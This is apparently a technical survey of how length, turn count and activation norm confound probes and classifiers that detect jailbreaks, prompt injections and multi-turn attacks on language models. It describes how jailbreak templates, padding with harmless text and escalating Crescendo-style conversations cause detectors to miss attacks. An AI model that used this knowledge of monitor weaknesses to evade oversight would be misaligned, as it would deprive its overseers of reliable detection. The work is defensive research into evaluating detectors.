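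In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested last-token probes on harmful requests with and without jailbreak templates. The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, which uses a last-token probe to determine whether to turn on a separate refusal mechanism. Doda trained the Mistral and OLMo3 probes on plain harmful and benign prompts and used SafeSwitch's published probe for Llama. The test requests came from SorryBench and the templates from HarmBench.

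| Prompts flagged by the probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in jailbreak templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Safe XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The harmful requests are the same in both conditions, so the templates must have caused the drop. The probes also caught at least 96% of the plain requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, which rules out a general failure on unfamiliar sources. When Doda made the probe's internal layer 16 times as wide, detection rose by about six points on Llama but fell by about eight on OLMo3. A template changes a prompt's length, framing and final words together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of length. Doda leaves jailbreaks of controlled length to future work.

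Doda then applied the same probes to every token. Doda could locate the original request inside the template in 279 of the 696 missed jailbreaks across the three models, and in every one of these the probe scored at least one token of the request above the threshold. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, while the score at the last token averaged 0.174. Doda concludes that the evidence of harm is present earlier in the prompt but that the probe no longer detects it at the end.

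Taking the maximum score over all tokens instead flagged 100% of the jailbreaks, but also 100% of XSTest's safe prompts. This weakens the evidence from the located requests, since the probe also gives high scores to some token in harmless prompts. The false-alarm rate is also far higher than the formula would predict for short questions if $p$ were 0.1%, so length can't be the main cause. A likelier cause is that SafeSwitch-style probes learn only from last tokens, so nothing in their training makes their scores meaningful at other tokens.

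Doda had more success with a score that uses the order of the tokens. Doda fitted one hidden Markov model to harmful prompts and another to benign prompts. These models describe a sequence as a series of switches between a few unobserved states. Each new prompt's score was how much better the first model fitted it than the second, divided by the number of tokens. This method caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts.

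Dividing by the number of tokens did not remove length from the score. Within each set of prompts, the rank correlation between length and score ranged from −0.03 for jailbreaks on Mistral to 0.48 for XSTest prompts on OLMo3. Doda takes these weak to moderate correlations as evidence that the score is not purely a measure of length. That is reasonable within each set, but the main comparison is between jailbreaks and XSTest prompts. A length-only baseline on the same prompts would show how much a length difference between the sets contributes, which a correlation within one set can't show.

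### What length matching changed

Saghir measured the contribution of length directly, on the somewhat different task of detecting unusual text. Detectors should give higher scores to inputs unlike a reference set of normal examples. The unusual inputs are toxic messages, jailbreaks, hateful tweets and spam, so only the jailbreak task closely resembles the usual safety benchmark.

Saghir compared four scores computed from the hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. CED-1C compares a text's distance from the reference set with the distances of selected normal examples. Input-D²H combines how widely the token vectors spread with how far their average moves between layers, and treats small values as unusual. Input-TV averages the token vectors at each layer and measures how much their distance from the reference changes between layers. These three are Saghir's adaptations of published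 methods, two of which were designed for a model's answers, so the results don't establish how well the original methods work. The last score, trajectory radius, is a Mahalanobis distance computed from nine features of how hidden states change across layers.

To match lengths, Saghir sorted the inputs into ten groups by token count and drew equal numbers of normal and unusual texts from each group that contained both. The table gives the AUROC before and after matching.

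| Score | Toxic chat | Jailbreaks | Hateful tweets | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CED-1C | 0.566 → 0.520 | 0.839 → 0.626 | 0.561 → 0.573 | 0.890 → 0.828 |
| Input-D²H | 0.678 → 0.504 | 0.836 → 0.455 | 0.551 → 0.514 | 0.919 → 0.530 |
| Input-TV | 0.311 → 0.411 | 0.300 → 0.533 | 0.395 → 0.415 | 0.528 → 0.805 |
| Trajectory radius | 0.419 → 0.420 | 0.765 → 0.850 | 0.379 → 0.395 | 0.828 → 0.848 |

Before length matching, Input-D²H was the best of the four on spam and nearly the best on jailbreaks. After matching, it was close to chance on spam and slightly below chance on jailbreaks. CED-1C lost much of its advantage on jailbreaks but kept most of it on spam. The hateful tweets provide a rough check on the method. Their average length already equaled that of the ordinary tweets, so matching should have changed little, and it moved no score by more than 0.04.

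Length had hidden the signal in Input-TV, whose AUROC on spam rose from near chance to 0.805. Averaging may explain why Input-TV and Input-D²H moved in opposite directions. An average over more tokens varies less, so it should move less between layers and stay closer to the reference. Input-D²H scores text as more unusual when the average moves little, which raises the scores of the longer class, while Input-TV scores text as more unusual when its distance changes a lot, which lowers them. Saghir did not test this explanation. In a separate test that cut the same texts to lengths between 32 and 512 tokens, two candidate features based on the relative size of the attention and feed-forward outputs had absolute correlations of 0.63 and 0.71 with length. Neither is among the nine features in the trajectory radius.

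In the trajectory-radius analysis, matching by length kept only 30% of the valid inputs in the spam task and 43% in the jailbreak task. The discarded spam data had too few counterparts of similar length in the other class. The matched AUROC on spam therefore applies only to lengths that spam and ordinary messages share, and it is based on 59 examples per class. When Saghir varied the number of length groups between five and 20, the matched AUROC of the trajectory radius changed by at most 0.021.

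Matching prompts by length does not remove other confounds. The jailbreaks and benign prompts in Saghir's data come from different collections, so the trajectory radius's AUROC of 0.850 on length-matched prompts may partly reflect differences between those collections. On held-out examples from the same data, the AUROC fell to 0.657, with only 18 examples per class and a 95% interval from 0.488 to 0.853.

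A detector can also fail for reasons unrelated to length. On the toxic chat and hateful tweets, the trajectory radius stayed below 0.5 after matching, so it ranked normal texts as more unusual. A linear classifier trained on labeled examples with the same nine features reached 0.644 on held-out tweets, compared with 0.444 for the distance score. Saghir traced the reversal to the spread of the two groups. A group's average squared distance from the reference is the squared distance of its center plus the spread of its members around that center. Compared with ordinary tweets, the hateful tweets had a slightly more distant center (+0.43) but a much smaller spread (−1.80), so on average they were closer to the reference.

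### From short prompts to long documents

Researchers often train probes on short prompts, while people use language models on whole documents and code repositories. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* measures how this mismatch affects probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The Google DeepMind researchers trained most of the probes and chose all the alarm thresholds without long prompts. They made long test prompts by surrounding short requests with public code. The benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

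| Probe | Short attacks missed | Short benign prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 13.69% | 1.05% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Learned attention weights | 9.98% | 0.3% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.37% | 1.01% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Sum of 20 maximums | 9.51% | 1.12% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Maximum over windows of 10 tokens | 8.58% | 0.7% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

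On short prompts, the five probes look much alike. On long ones, the mean-pooled probe missed almost every attack and the sum of maximums flagged most of the benign prompts, as the pooling arithmetic predicts. Very small error rates per token are enough to cause this. By the false-alarm formula, flagging 82% of prompts with 900,000 tokens takes only about two false alarms per million tokens. (The formula is only approximate here, since this probe adds up several maximums.)

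The reason for the attention probe's failure is less clear. Despite the paper's warning about false alarms from learned attention weights, this probe raised none on long prompts and missed most of the attacks, seemingly because of dilution. The softmax function that sets the weights gives every token a share above zero, and hundreds of thousands of small shares can outweigh a few large ones.

The researchers selected the probe in the last row, which takes a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and then the maximum over all windows. Averaging reduces the effect of isolated high scores, and taking the maximum keeps a short attack from being diluted by the surrounding code. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, with 1.34% of long attacks missed and 1.17% of benign prompts flagged, but it took 22 times as much compute. The selected probe still missed 42.46%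 of the attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

Dilution also affects detectors that read text instead of hidden states. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model, to classify the text, it missed 11.37% of the short attacks and 55.41% of the long ones.

Prompt injection raises the same issue, since the attack is often a sentence or a paragraph inside a document. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) report in *LongPIBench* that most earlier prompt injection benchmarks use texts of tens to a few hundred tokens. Theirs uses academic papers, résumés, code changes and email threads of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. They attacked the detectors with a message posing as a trusted authority, such as conference organizers.

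PIShield, the linear probe on the last token, raised no false alarms on the synthetic documents but missed 13% of the attacks in code reviews, 34% in papers, 45% in résumés and 85% in emails. On real documents, it missed 18% to 74% of the attacks. Attention Tracker missed fewer attacks, at most 21% on the synthetic documents, but flagged 23% to 43% of the clean ones. Several of the detectors that use only the text flagged either every document or none.

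These results show that the detectors fail on long documents, but they don't establish that length is the reason, because Liu and colleagues did not run the detectors on shortened versions of the same documents. PIShield's failures might also reflect how many of the attacks succeeded. It was weaker on successful attacks than on failed ones in Gupta and Tembey's tests, and most attacks in the new benchmark succeeded. Liu and colleagues did run a controlled test of length, but on defenses that try to keep a model from obeying an injection. One of these, a specially trained version of Llama called MetaSecAlign 8B, blocked every attack when the model received only a paper's abstract. When it received the full paper, 78% of the attacks succeeded. The two tests differed only in the amount of harmless text and a minor detail of the instructions.

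Liu and colleagues also tried cutting each document into segments and flagging it if the detector flagged any segment. Smaller segments reduced missed attacks but increased false alarms. This is maximum pooling again, with segments in place of tokens. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean segments will flag 63% of clean documents with 100 segments.

Adding harmless text makes a prompt longer and lowers its harmful share, so neither of these benchmarks can separate the effects of length and harmful share. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) separates them by varying the length from 600 to 6,000 tokens and, independently, the harmful share from 5% to 50%. It tests language models that read the text and point out harmful sentences, but the same design would work for probes.

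### Whether length is a legitimate cue

If real attacks are longer than ordinary prompts, a detector could reasonably use length as evidence of an attack, much as a spam filter uses the number of links in an email. This argument is fair for a service with short, uniform inputs, such as a form for customer questions, where an unusually long entry may well deserve a closer look.

The link between prompt length and attacks holds only as long as attackers and ordinary users keep their present habits, and attackers can easily change theirs. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compares attack methods whose prompts range from fewer than 10 tokens to about 480. An injection can be a single sentence asking for a high rating, hidden in a paper that would be long without it. If the detector uses mean pooling, an attacker can also add harmless text to lower the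 score.

The length of ordinary prompts may change for reasons unrelated to the detector. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and that 80% of attacks but only 10% of ordinary prompts have more than 300 tokens. Flagging every prompt above 300 tokens would catch most attacks, but fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct. If users then started pasting in documents and 40% of ordinary prompts exceeded 300 tokens, the share of correct alarms would fall to about 0.2%, even with no change in the attacks. The AUROC from the original benchmark would not reflect this drop.

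Even where length is useful, a detector can measure it without hidden states. Counting tokens takes almost no compute. An operator can inspect a token counter and adjust it or switch it off when the traffic changes, but has no such control over length in a probe that has learned it along with other cues.

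## Conversation length and path-length features

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker starts with harmless questions and moves toward a forbidden request over several messages. Each message may look innocent on its own, so some researchers represent every turn as a vector and measure how the vectors change from turn to turn. They expect the total distance between successive vectors to be larger when an attacker steers the conversation from one subject to another than in an ordinary conversation. *NeuroFilter* (2026), for example, tracks the cumulative drift of a model's hidden states to catch these attacks. But the total distance also grows as a conversation gets longer.

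### Measures of a path

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the vectors for $n$ successive turns. Alongside path length $L$, researchers commonly use net displacement $D$, directness $\eta$ and average step $\bar s$:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lVert x_{i+1} - x_i \rVert, \qquad D = \lVert x_n - x_1 \rVert, \qquad \eta = \frac{D}{L}, \qquad \bar s = \frac{L}{n-1}$$

Suppose each turn of a conversation is represented by a vector with two coordinates, and the first three turns lie at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4). The user then asks two harmless follow-up questions, which lie at (0, 4) and (0, 0).

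| Measure | First three turns | All five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | 7 | 14 |
| Net displacement | 5 | 0 |
| Directness | 0.71 | 0 |
| Average step | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Adding two harmless questions doubled the path length. A conversation with $n$ turns has $n-1$ steps, so if the average step size is $m$, the expected path length is $(n-1)m$. An eight-turn chat has seven steps and a four-turn attack has three, so with steps of equal size the chat's path is more than twice as long. Any other sum of non-negative terms over turns grows with the number of turns in the same way.

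Features divided by the number of turns or by the path length often still depend on conversation length. Suppose every turn lies at the same distance $c$ from every other turn, as might roughly happen if each turn changed the subject. Then the path length is $L = (n-1)c$ and the displacement is $D = c$, so the directness, $D/L$, is $1/(n-1)$. This gives 0.33 for every four-turn conversation and 0.14 for every eight-turn one, even though both move in the same way. If the steps instead form a random walk, displacement grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so directness still falls as the conversation goes on.

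The average step does better, since it equals $c$ at any length in this example. But it still depends on length if step size changes during a conversation. With a first step of 6 and later steps of 2, the average is 4 after three turns and 2.6 after eight. An average over few steps also varies more by chance, as does mean pooling over few tokens.

Path length divided by average step is exactly $n-1$, so a classifier that receives both measures has enough information to recover the turn count, even if the researcher has left it out.

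### Attacks that succeed early

*PsychoPass* directly measures this effect in 7,525 attack conversations generated for the study with Crescendo, a method in which each request builds on the target's previous answer and goes slightly further. Llama-3.1-8B played the attacker against four target models, and another language model judged the answers. Each conversation ended when the judge declared a success or after eight turns.

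The attacks succeeded 69.6% of the time, in 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack ran to the eight-turn limit. The data contain no benign conversations, so the task was to tell successful attacks from failed ones rather than from ordinary use.

The study took its vectors from text encoders, not from the hidden states of the attacked models. One encoder weighted the words in each message by how distinctive they were, and the other was a neural embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Length affects a sum of vectors the same way whether they come from text encoders or hidden states, but the study can't establish how much information about an attack the attacked models' hidden states contain.

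Each turn supplied two vectors, one for the user's message and one for the reply. The researchers computed the measures above, displacement divided by the number of messages, and several statistics of how individual coordinates change over time. They then trained logistic regression and boosted decision trees on these features. The AUROC was 0.991 with or without the number of turns as a feature. Turn count was the most important feature when it was included, and path length was the most important when it wasn't. The classifiers could still have recovered the turn count from path length and average step, which were both among the features.

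*PsychoPass* gives no AUROC for turn count alone, but its other figures imply a value of at least about 0.94. Every failure took eight turns, so ranking shorter conversations as likelier successes orders every success-failure pair correctly, except for ties with successes that also took eight. The dataset sizes imply that only about 12% of successes took six turns or more. The lower limit assumes that all of these took eight and counts each tie as half correct.

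### What remained at six turns

The researchers next kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut each to its first six. This left 2,926 conversations, 21.9% of them successful attacks. The AUROC fell to between 0.653 and 0.700, depending on the encoder and classifier. The classifiers caught 66% to 69% of the successful attacks, but only 29% to 32% of their alarms were correct. If every conversation had been flagged, 21.9% of the alarms would have been correct, so the classifiers added some information.

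The cut also changed the mix of attacks, removing about 88% of the successes and almost none of the failures. The remaining successes had taken at least six turns, so the lower AUROC applies only to slow successes. This test can't show whether quick successes are easier or harder to distinguish from failures by their shape.

Some of the remaining attacks succeeded on the sixth turn, so their vectors included the harmful answer that the classifier was supposed to predict. Shorter prefixes avoid this problem, because none of these attacks had succeeded by the fifth turn. In one run with the word-based encoder and logistic regression, the AUROC was 0.697 with six turns, 0.668 with five and 0.609 with only two. The early turns therefore contained some signal, but it was weak.

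*PsychoPass* compares these results with Llama Guard 4, a guard model that looks for harmful content. Llama Guard's AUROC was 0.575 with six turns and between 0.488 and 0.522 with fewer. The comparison favors the trained classifiers because every conversation in the test was an attack, and only the classifiers had been trained to predict whether an attack would succeed.

The remaining signal may also include confounds other than length. The researchers ran two attacks for each harmful objective and then split the conversations at random, so attacks with the same objective could appear in both the training and test sets. Success rates varied from 48% to 81% across target models. A feature that identified the objective or the target model could therefore help predict the outcome, even if it reflected nothing about how attacks unfold. Testing on objectives and target models absent from the training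 set would show how much of the signal comes from these confounds.

### Splitting the score into length and shape

*PsychoPass* also estimates how much of the original separation came from length. Let $d_\ell$ be the gap between the average length features of successes and failures, in standard deviations, and let $d_s$ be the corresponding gap for shape features. If both kinds of feature are normally distributed with equal variance in the two classes, and are independent within each class, then

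$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_\ell^2 + d_s^2}{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At equal length, $d_\ell$ is zero.

An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to a combined gap $\sqrt{d_\ell^2 + d_s^2}$ of about 3.35, and an AUROC of 0.700 corresponds to a shape gap of about 0.74. The length gap is then $\sqrt{3.35^2 - 0.74^2}$, or about 3.27. By this calculation, length accounts for 95.1% of the squared separation.

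That percentage is misleadingly precise. Turn count is far from normally distributed, since every failure has exactly eight turns. The 0.700 also comes from the small group of slow successes, while the 0.991 comes from all conversations. The researchers used both AUROCs to calculate the length gap, so the drop between the two experiments is not an independent test of the formula, although they present it as something the formula predicts. The formula does illustrate how a near-perfect classifier can contain a weak shape signal that adds very little to its score.

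### When turn count alone is perfect

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) reports an even more extreme case in CoSafe, a public set of 1,800 conversations. The 750 positive examples are gradually escalating attacks with three user turns each, while the 1,050 negative examples have one user turn each. Turn count alone therefore has an AUROC of 1.0, and positives and negatives cannot be compared at equal turn counts. Many of the negatives are also direct attacks, so the label separates gradual attacks from other conversations rather than unsafe conversations from safe ones.

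The detector Mishra and colleagues tested also works on text, not hidden states. It takes a weighted sum of how far the conversation has drifted from its opening, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed and how quickly its refusals are declining. On CoSafe, this sum had an AUROC of 0.9999. A one-turn conversation can't drift from its opening, so its score was close to zero regardless of content. GPT-4o-mini, which read the full conversations, had an AUROC of only 0.659, perhaps because both classes contain attacks.

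For a length-matched test, the researchers compared the 750 gradual attacks with 132 ordinary three-turn chats from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. They also tested CRA-Net, a small neural network that reads the three signals and several other features turn by turn. During training, a penalty discouraged CRA-Net from encoding the turn number.

| Score | AUROC on CoSafe, three turns against one | AUROC against three-turn ordinary chats |
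|---|---|---|
| Turn count | 1.000 | about 0.50 |
| Weighted sum | 0.9999 | 0.083 |
| CRA-Net | 1.000 | 0.992 |

The weighted sum went from near-perfect to almost completely backwards. Mishra and colleagues explain that drift responds to topic variety, and ordinary users changed topic more than attackers. A detector that treats distance from the opening as a sign of danger would therefore flag ordinary chats first.

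Turn count can't explain why CRA-Net kept nearly all of its AUROC, but the source of the conversations might, since every attack came from CoSafe and every ordinary chat from ShareGPT. Mishra and colleagues also report that CRA-Net flagged 45% of the ordinary chats at a threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks. That threshold presumably came from other data, because with an AUROC of 0.992, a threshold that caught 90% of these attacks could flag at most about 8% of the chats.

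In a harder test, the researchers trained CRA-Net only on synthetic conversations in which both classes had eight user turns. It then separated the CoSafe attacks from 222 three-turn ShareGPT chats with an AUROC of 0.919. But at the threshold chosen on synthetic data, it detected only 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the chats. This test is better evidence of a signal beyond length because CRA-Net was trained on neither source, though the two sources may still differ in ways unrelated to harm.

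The synthetic data also show that equal turn counts don't guarantee a difficult benchmark. When both classes had eight turns and matching topics, the weighted sum reached an AUROC of 0.598 and CRA-Net reached 0.993. Mishra and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase the conversation templates. When they retrained and retested CRA-Net on this more varied set, its AUROC fell to 0.829. They conclude that the original score depended partly on recognizing a small set of templates.

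### Path length in hidden states

Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, applied path features to the hidden states of the attacked models. At each user turn, Kulkarni took the last token's hidden state from one layer and added five features:

- the size of the latest step
- the cosine between the current and previous hidden states
- the path length so far
- the change in step size
- the average step so far

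Boosted decision trees then scored each turn, and the detector flagged a conversation if any turn's score exceeded the threshold. On 797 held-out synthetic conversations with Gemma 3 27B, the detector caught 76.2% of attacks using the hidden state alone. Adding the five features raised this to 93.8%, with 3.5% of benign conversations flagged. Kulkarni attributes the improvement to "adversarial restlessness", meaning that an attack moves the hidden state each time the attack enters a new phase.

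Kulkarni does not describe matching the turn counts of attacks and benign conversations, and gives no turn-count baseline. To counter a length effect, Kulkarni capped the input at 4,096 tokens and dropped turn number from the features. Detection rose by 1.2 points without turn number, which Kulkarni takes as evidence that turn number had introduced a confound. But turn number can still be recovered from two of the remaining features, because the path length so far divided by the average step so far equals the turn number minus one. Decision trees can approximate this ratio, though they don't compute it directly.

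Another of Kulkarni's analyses suggests that turn number mattered to the classifier when it was available as a feature. On Gemma, turn number accounted for 4.6% of total feature importance, compared with 6.1% for all the trajectory features together. Tens of thousands of content features accounted for the rest. Turn number is informative partly because overtly harmful requests come late in the synthetic attacks, on average about 81% of the way through.

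Kulkarni also generated attacks with a longer steering phase before the first openly harmful turn. The share of attacks caught before that turn rose from 22–26% to 66–83% across four models. This increase could reflect earlier recognition of steering, but a detector that responded only to accumulated distance would also improve, because it would have more turns in which to reach its threshold. Telling these explanations apart would require benign conversations of the same length.

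### Tests on real conversations

Probes trained only on synthetic data flagged 99.1% of the benign conversations when Kulkarni applied them to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats. Kulkarni attributes this to the limited diversity of the synthetic data, but length may also have contributed. One of Kulkarni's example prompts for synthetic attacks asked for 10 to 14 messages, or about five to seven from the user, while the LMSYS sample included only conversations with at least seven user turns. Many ordinary chats may therefore have had paths as long as those of the attacks in training.

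A threshold on path length caught 99% to 100% of attacks in a combined test set of synthetic and real conversations, but it flagged 29% to 62% of the benign ones. The five features flagged more than half of the benign conversations when used without the hidden state. These false-alarm rates make path features look much less useful than the jump from 76.2% to 93.8% does.

Training on a mixture of synthetic conversations, LMSYS and SafeDialBench worked far better. On the combined test set, the best of the four models caught 89.4% of attacks and flagged 2.4% of benign conversations. The probes caught at least 99.5% of the attacks in SafeDialBench, which contains no benign conversations, but only 52% to 58% of those in LMSYS. When Kulkarni left SafeDialBench out of training, the probes caught none of its attacks, and without LMSYS in training, they flagged every benign LMSYS conversation.

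Kulkarni also reports results on LMSYS by number of turns, for probes with mixed training.

| Turns | Attacks caught | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 53–58% | 4.6–5.7% |
| 11 to 20 | 55–66% | 3.9–6.1% |
| More than 20 | 31–42% | 0–2.9% |

These results suggest that the retrained probes were not merely counting turns. A turn counter would have raised the most alarms on the longest conversations, but these probes raised the fewest. They also flagged far more attacks than benign conversations within each length range. The ranges are broad, and the probes used the full hidden state as well as the path features, so the table can't show how much the shape of the path contributed.

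The relationship between risk and path length or drift also changes direction across datasets. In Kulkarni's data, long paths indicate an attack, but in *PsychoPass* they indicate a failed attack, because successful attacks stopped early. Among the length-matched conversations of Mishra and colleagues, the ordinary chats drifted further. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which examines 36,951 turns from nine models, found that greater cumulative drift went with a lower risk of inconsistent answers. It suggests that models adapt in conversations that continue through several changes of subject. The pattern could also arise without adaptation, because a conversation can accumulate drift only by continuing. A detector that learned the direction from one of these datasets could rank conversations from another backwards.

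### Comparing the same turn

A better comparison keeps the number of turns equal at every point. Liang, Yu and colleagues (*Geometry of Divergence*, 2026) studied this in language models that solved mathematics, coding and customer-service tasks over several turns. The labels were correct and incorrect rather than safe and unsafe, but length posed the same problem. Incorrect episodes ran longer because the models retried steps and stalled. Liang and colleagues warn that a longer trajectory accumulates more variance even if correctness makes no difference.

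To correct for this, they aligned the episodes by turn. They took one hidden state per turn, at the last token of the user's message, and numbered the turns from the start. For each turn, they computed the turning angle and how quickly the hidden states were spreading out, using only the states up to that point. A comparison at turn 5 therefore uses the same number of hidden states from every episode, regardless of the episode's full length.

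Averaging over whole episodes can reintroduce a length artifact. Liang and colleagues' main comparison uses each episode's average cosine between successive steps. Incorrect episodes had a lower mean in all six combinations of task and model, by 0.03 to 0.15. But if the cosine were 0 up to turn 4 and −0.2 from turn 5 onward in every episode, an episode that ended at turn 4 would average 0, while one that ended at turn 10 would average −0.13. That difference is as large as most of those they found, although the two episodes are identical at every turn they share. Comparing the cosines turn by turn, as Liang and colleagues also did for the mathematics tasks, avoids this problem.

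Aligning episodes by turn doesn't correct for which episodes are still running. If correct episodes usually finish early, the few that reach turn 10 are unusually difficult or slow, so a difference at that turn may reflect which tasks remain. The six-turn test in *PsychoPass*, for example, included only slow successes. Token counts can also differ at the same turn. One episode may reach turn 5 after a few hundred tokens and another after several thousand, so the effects of prompt length on the last token's hidden state can remain.

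## How activation norm imitates a safety signal

Even when safe and unsafe inputs have the same length, a detector's score may depend on the hidden state's norm instead of its meaning. The norm varies with the layer, the token's position and the chat template, and after pooling it also varies with the number of tokens. Magnitude detectors use the norm directly, but the norm also affects linear probes and distance scores.

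### Norm in probe and distance scores

The score of a linear probe is the same as

$$w \cdot h + b = \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta + b$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $h$. Suppose $\lVert w \rVert = 1$, $\cos\theta = 0.1$ and $b = -2.5$. A hidden state with a norm of 20 scores −0.5, and one with a norm of 30 scores 0.5. If the alarm threshold is 0, the probe flags only the larger vector, even though both point in the same direction. With a cosine of −0.1, the larger vector would have the lower score.

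A probe can also learn to track the norm during training. A linear function cannot compute the norm of an arbitrary vector, but hidden states tend to point in similar directions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes this property, called anisotropy, as an expected cosine close to one between the hidden states of random tokens. A hidden state's projection onto the shared direction is therefore nearly proportional to its norm. If unsafe prompts in the training data produce hidden states with larger norms, a probe can separate the classes by weighting that direction.

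For a detector that measures distance from a center $\mu$, the norm enters through

$$\lVert h - \mu \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert \mu \rVert^2 - 2\,\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert \mu \rVert \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between $h$ and $\mu$. If $\mu$ has a norm of 20, a hidden state in exactly the same direction with a norm of 30 is 10 units away and may look unusual only because of its size.

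A small norm can have the opposite effect and make an unusual input look normal. Suppose the center $\mu$ has norm 20 and a typical safe hidden state is 25 units from it. A hidden state at right angles to $\mu$ with a norm of only 5 is $\sqrt{400 + 25}$, or about 20.6, units from $\mu$, which is closer than the typical safe state.

*Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports this problem in out-of-distribution detection, where magnitude detectors originated. Mahalanobis scores often correlated strongly with the norm, and the detector systematically accepted unusual inputs with small norms. The proposed remedy is to divide every vector by its norm before computing the distance. This improved detection consistently across tasks and network designs and greatly weakened the correlation with the original norm.

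### Where norm differences come from

In the common "pre-norm" design, a language model rescales the hidden state before each block uses it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that each block therefore depends far more on the hidden state's direction than on its scale, and a coordinate can become very large without much effect on what the block computes. A probe on raw hidden states does not rescale them.

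Norms tend to grow from layer to layer because each layer adds its output to the running vector. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives the simplest case, in which $L$ layers add independent vectors with a norm of 1. The squared norms add up, so the sum has a norm of about $\sqrt{L}$. The norm grows faster if the outputs point in similar directions, and *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that early in training it can be roughly proportional to the number of layers. The *Primer* cites a 2023 study by Heimersheim and Turner that found exponential growth in several trained models.

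The growth of activation norm across layers matters little to a detector that uses one layer. But if the norm rises by 10% per layer, it is about 21 times as large after 32 layers, so the last few layers dominate any unnormalized distance or path length across layers. The growth also changes turning angles.

Some of the largest norms come from a few coordinates. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that at a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest coordinate had a magnitude of 2,622, while the median was 0.2. They call a value a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In a short text with about 40,000 values per layer, they found at most four, all in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token had them, while in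 Mixtral-8x7B they also occurred at words such as "and" and "of". *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that massive activations appear within a single layer in some models and build up over many layers in others.

If the coordinates of an ordinary token are roughly normally distributed with a median magnitude of 0.2, its norm is about 20. A token with a coordinate of 2,622 has a norm more than 100 times as large. Yet massive activations like this one work much like constants and contain almost no information about the prompt. When Sun and colleagues replaced those in LLaMA2-7B with their averages over 100 texts, the model's mean accuracy on five tasks went from 68.95% to 68.94%. The model still needs these values, since setting them to zero reduced its accuracy to 36.75%.

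The chat template can change which tokens have these large norms. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that when a Mistral-7B prompt starts with a beginning-of-text token, that token has massive activations and the first delimiter no longer does. Two datasets with different templates may therefore have different pooled norms even if the users' words are identical. Differences in punctuation could have a similar effect in a model like LLaMA2-7B, where a prompt without a period or line break has only two massive activations.

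*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measures how much norms vary in ten collections of text. The table gives the norm's standard deviation as a share of its mean, at a layer three quarters of the way through each model.

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% |
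| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% |

Pooling over all tokens mixes positions whose typical norms differ greatly, especially the first token's in Llama and Qwen. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that Gemma's last-token norms vary so much because the model normalizes at a different point. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), however, reports tightly concentrated norms in several models, including other Gemma models, and concludes that hidden states differ mostly in direction.

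These results suggest that norm is a smaller problem for last-token probes on Llama or Qwen than for detectors that pool all tokens. But norm could still be a problem for these probes, because the averages in the table describe variation within a collection, not differences between collections. If norms in two collections each varied by 8% and their means differed by 10%, a detector using only the norm would have an AUROC of about 0.81, assuming normal distributions.

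### How averaging turns length into norm

Mean pooling makes the norm depend on the number of tokens, even if every token comes from the same distribution. Write each token's hidden state as $h_t = m + e_t$, where $m$ is a shared mean and $e_t$ is independent noise with a variance of 1 in each of $d$ coordinates. When the detector averages $n$ tokens, the mean stays the same but the variance of the noise falls to $1/n$ per coordinate. The expected squared norm of the average $\bar h$ is therefore

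$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \bar h \rVert^2 = \lVert m \rVert^2 + \frac{d}{n}$$

If $m$ has a norm of 20 and $d$ is 4,096, the root-mean-square norm is $\sqrt{400 + 409.6}$, or about 28.5, for a 10-token prompt and $\sqrt{400 + 20.5}$, or about 20.5, for a 200-token prompt.

This difference is large compared with the variation among prompts of the same length, because noise in thousands of coordinates nearly averages out. If the noise is normally distributed, the norm of a 10-token prompt has a standard deviation of only about 0.3, and that of a 200-token prompt is smaller still. A magnitude detector could therefore separate the two groups almost perfectly without any information about harm. Real tokens are correlated, so averaging over 200 tokens reduces the noise less than this calculation assumes. Massive activations, however, strengthen the effect. A coordinate of 2,600 at the first token contributes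 260 to the average of a 10-token prompt, but 13 to that of a 200-token prompt.

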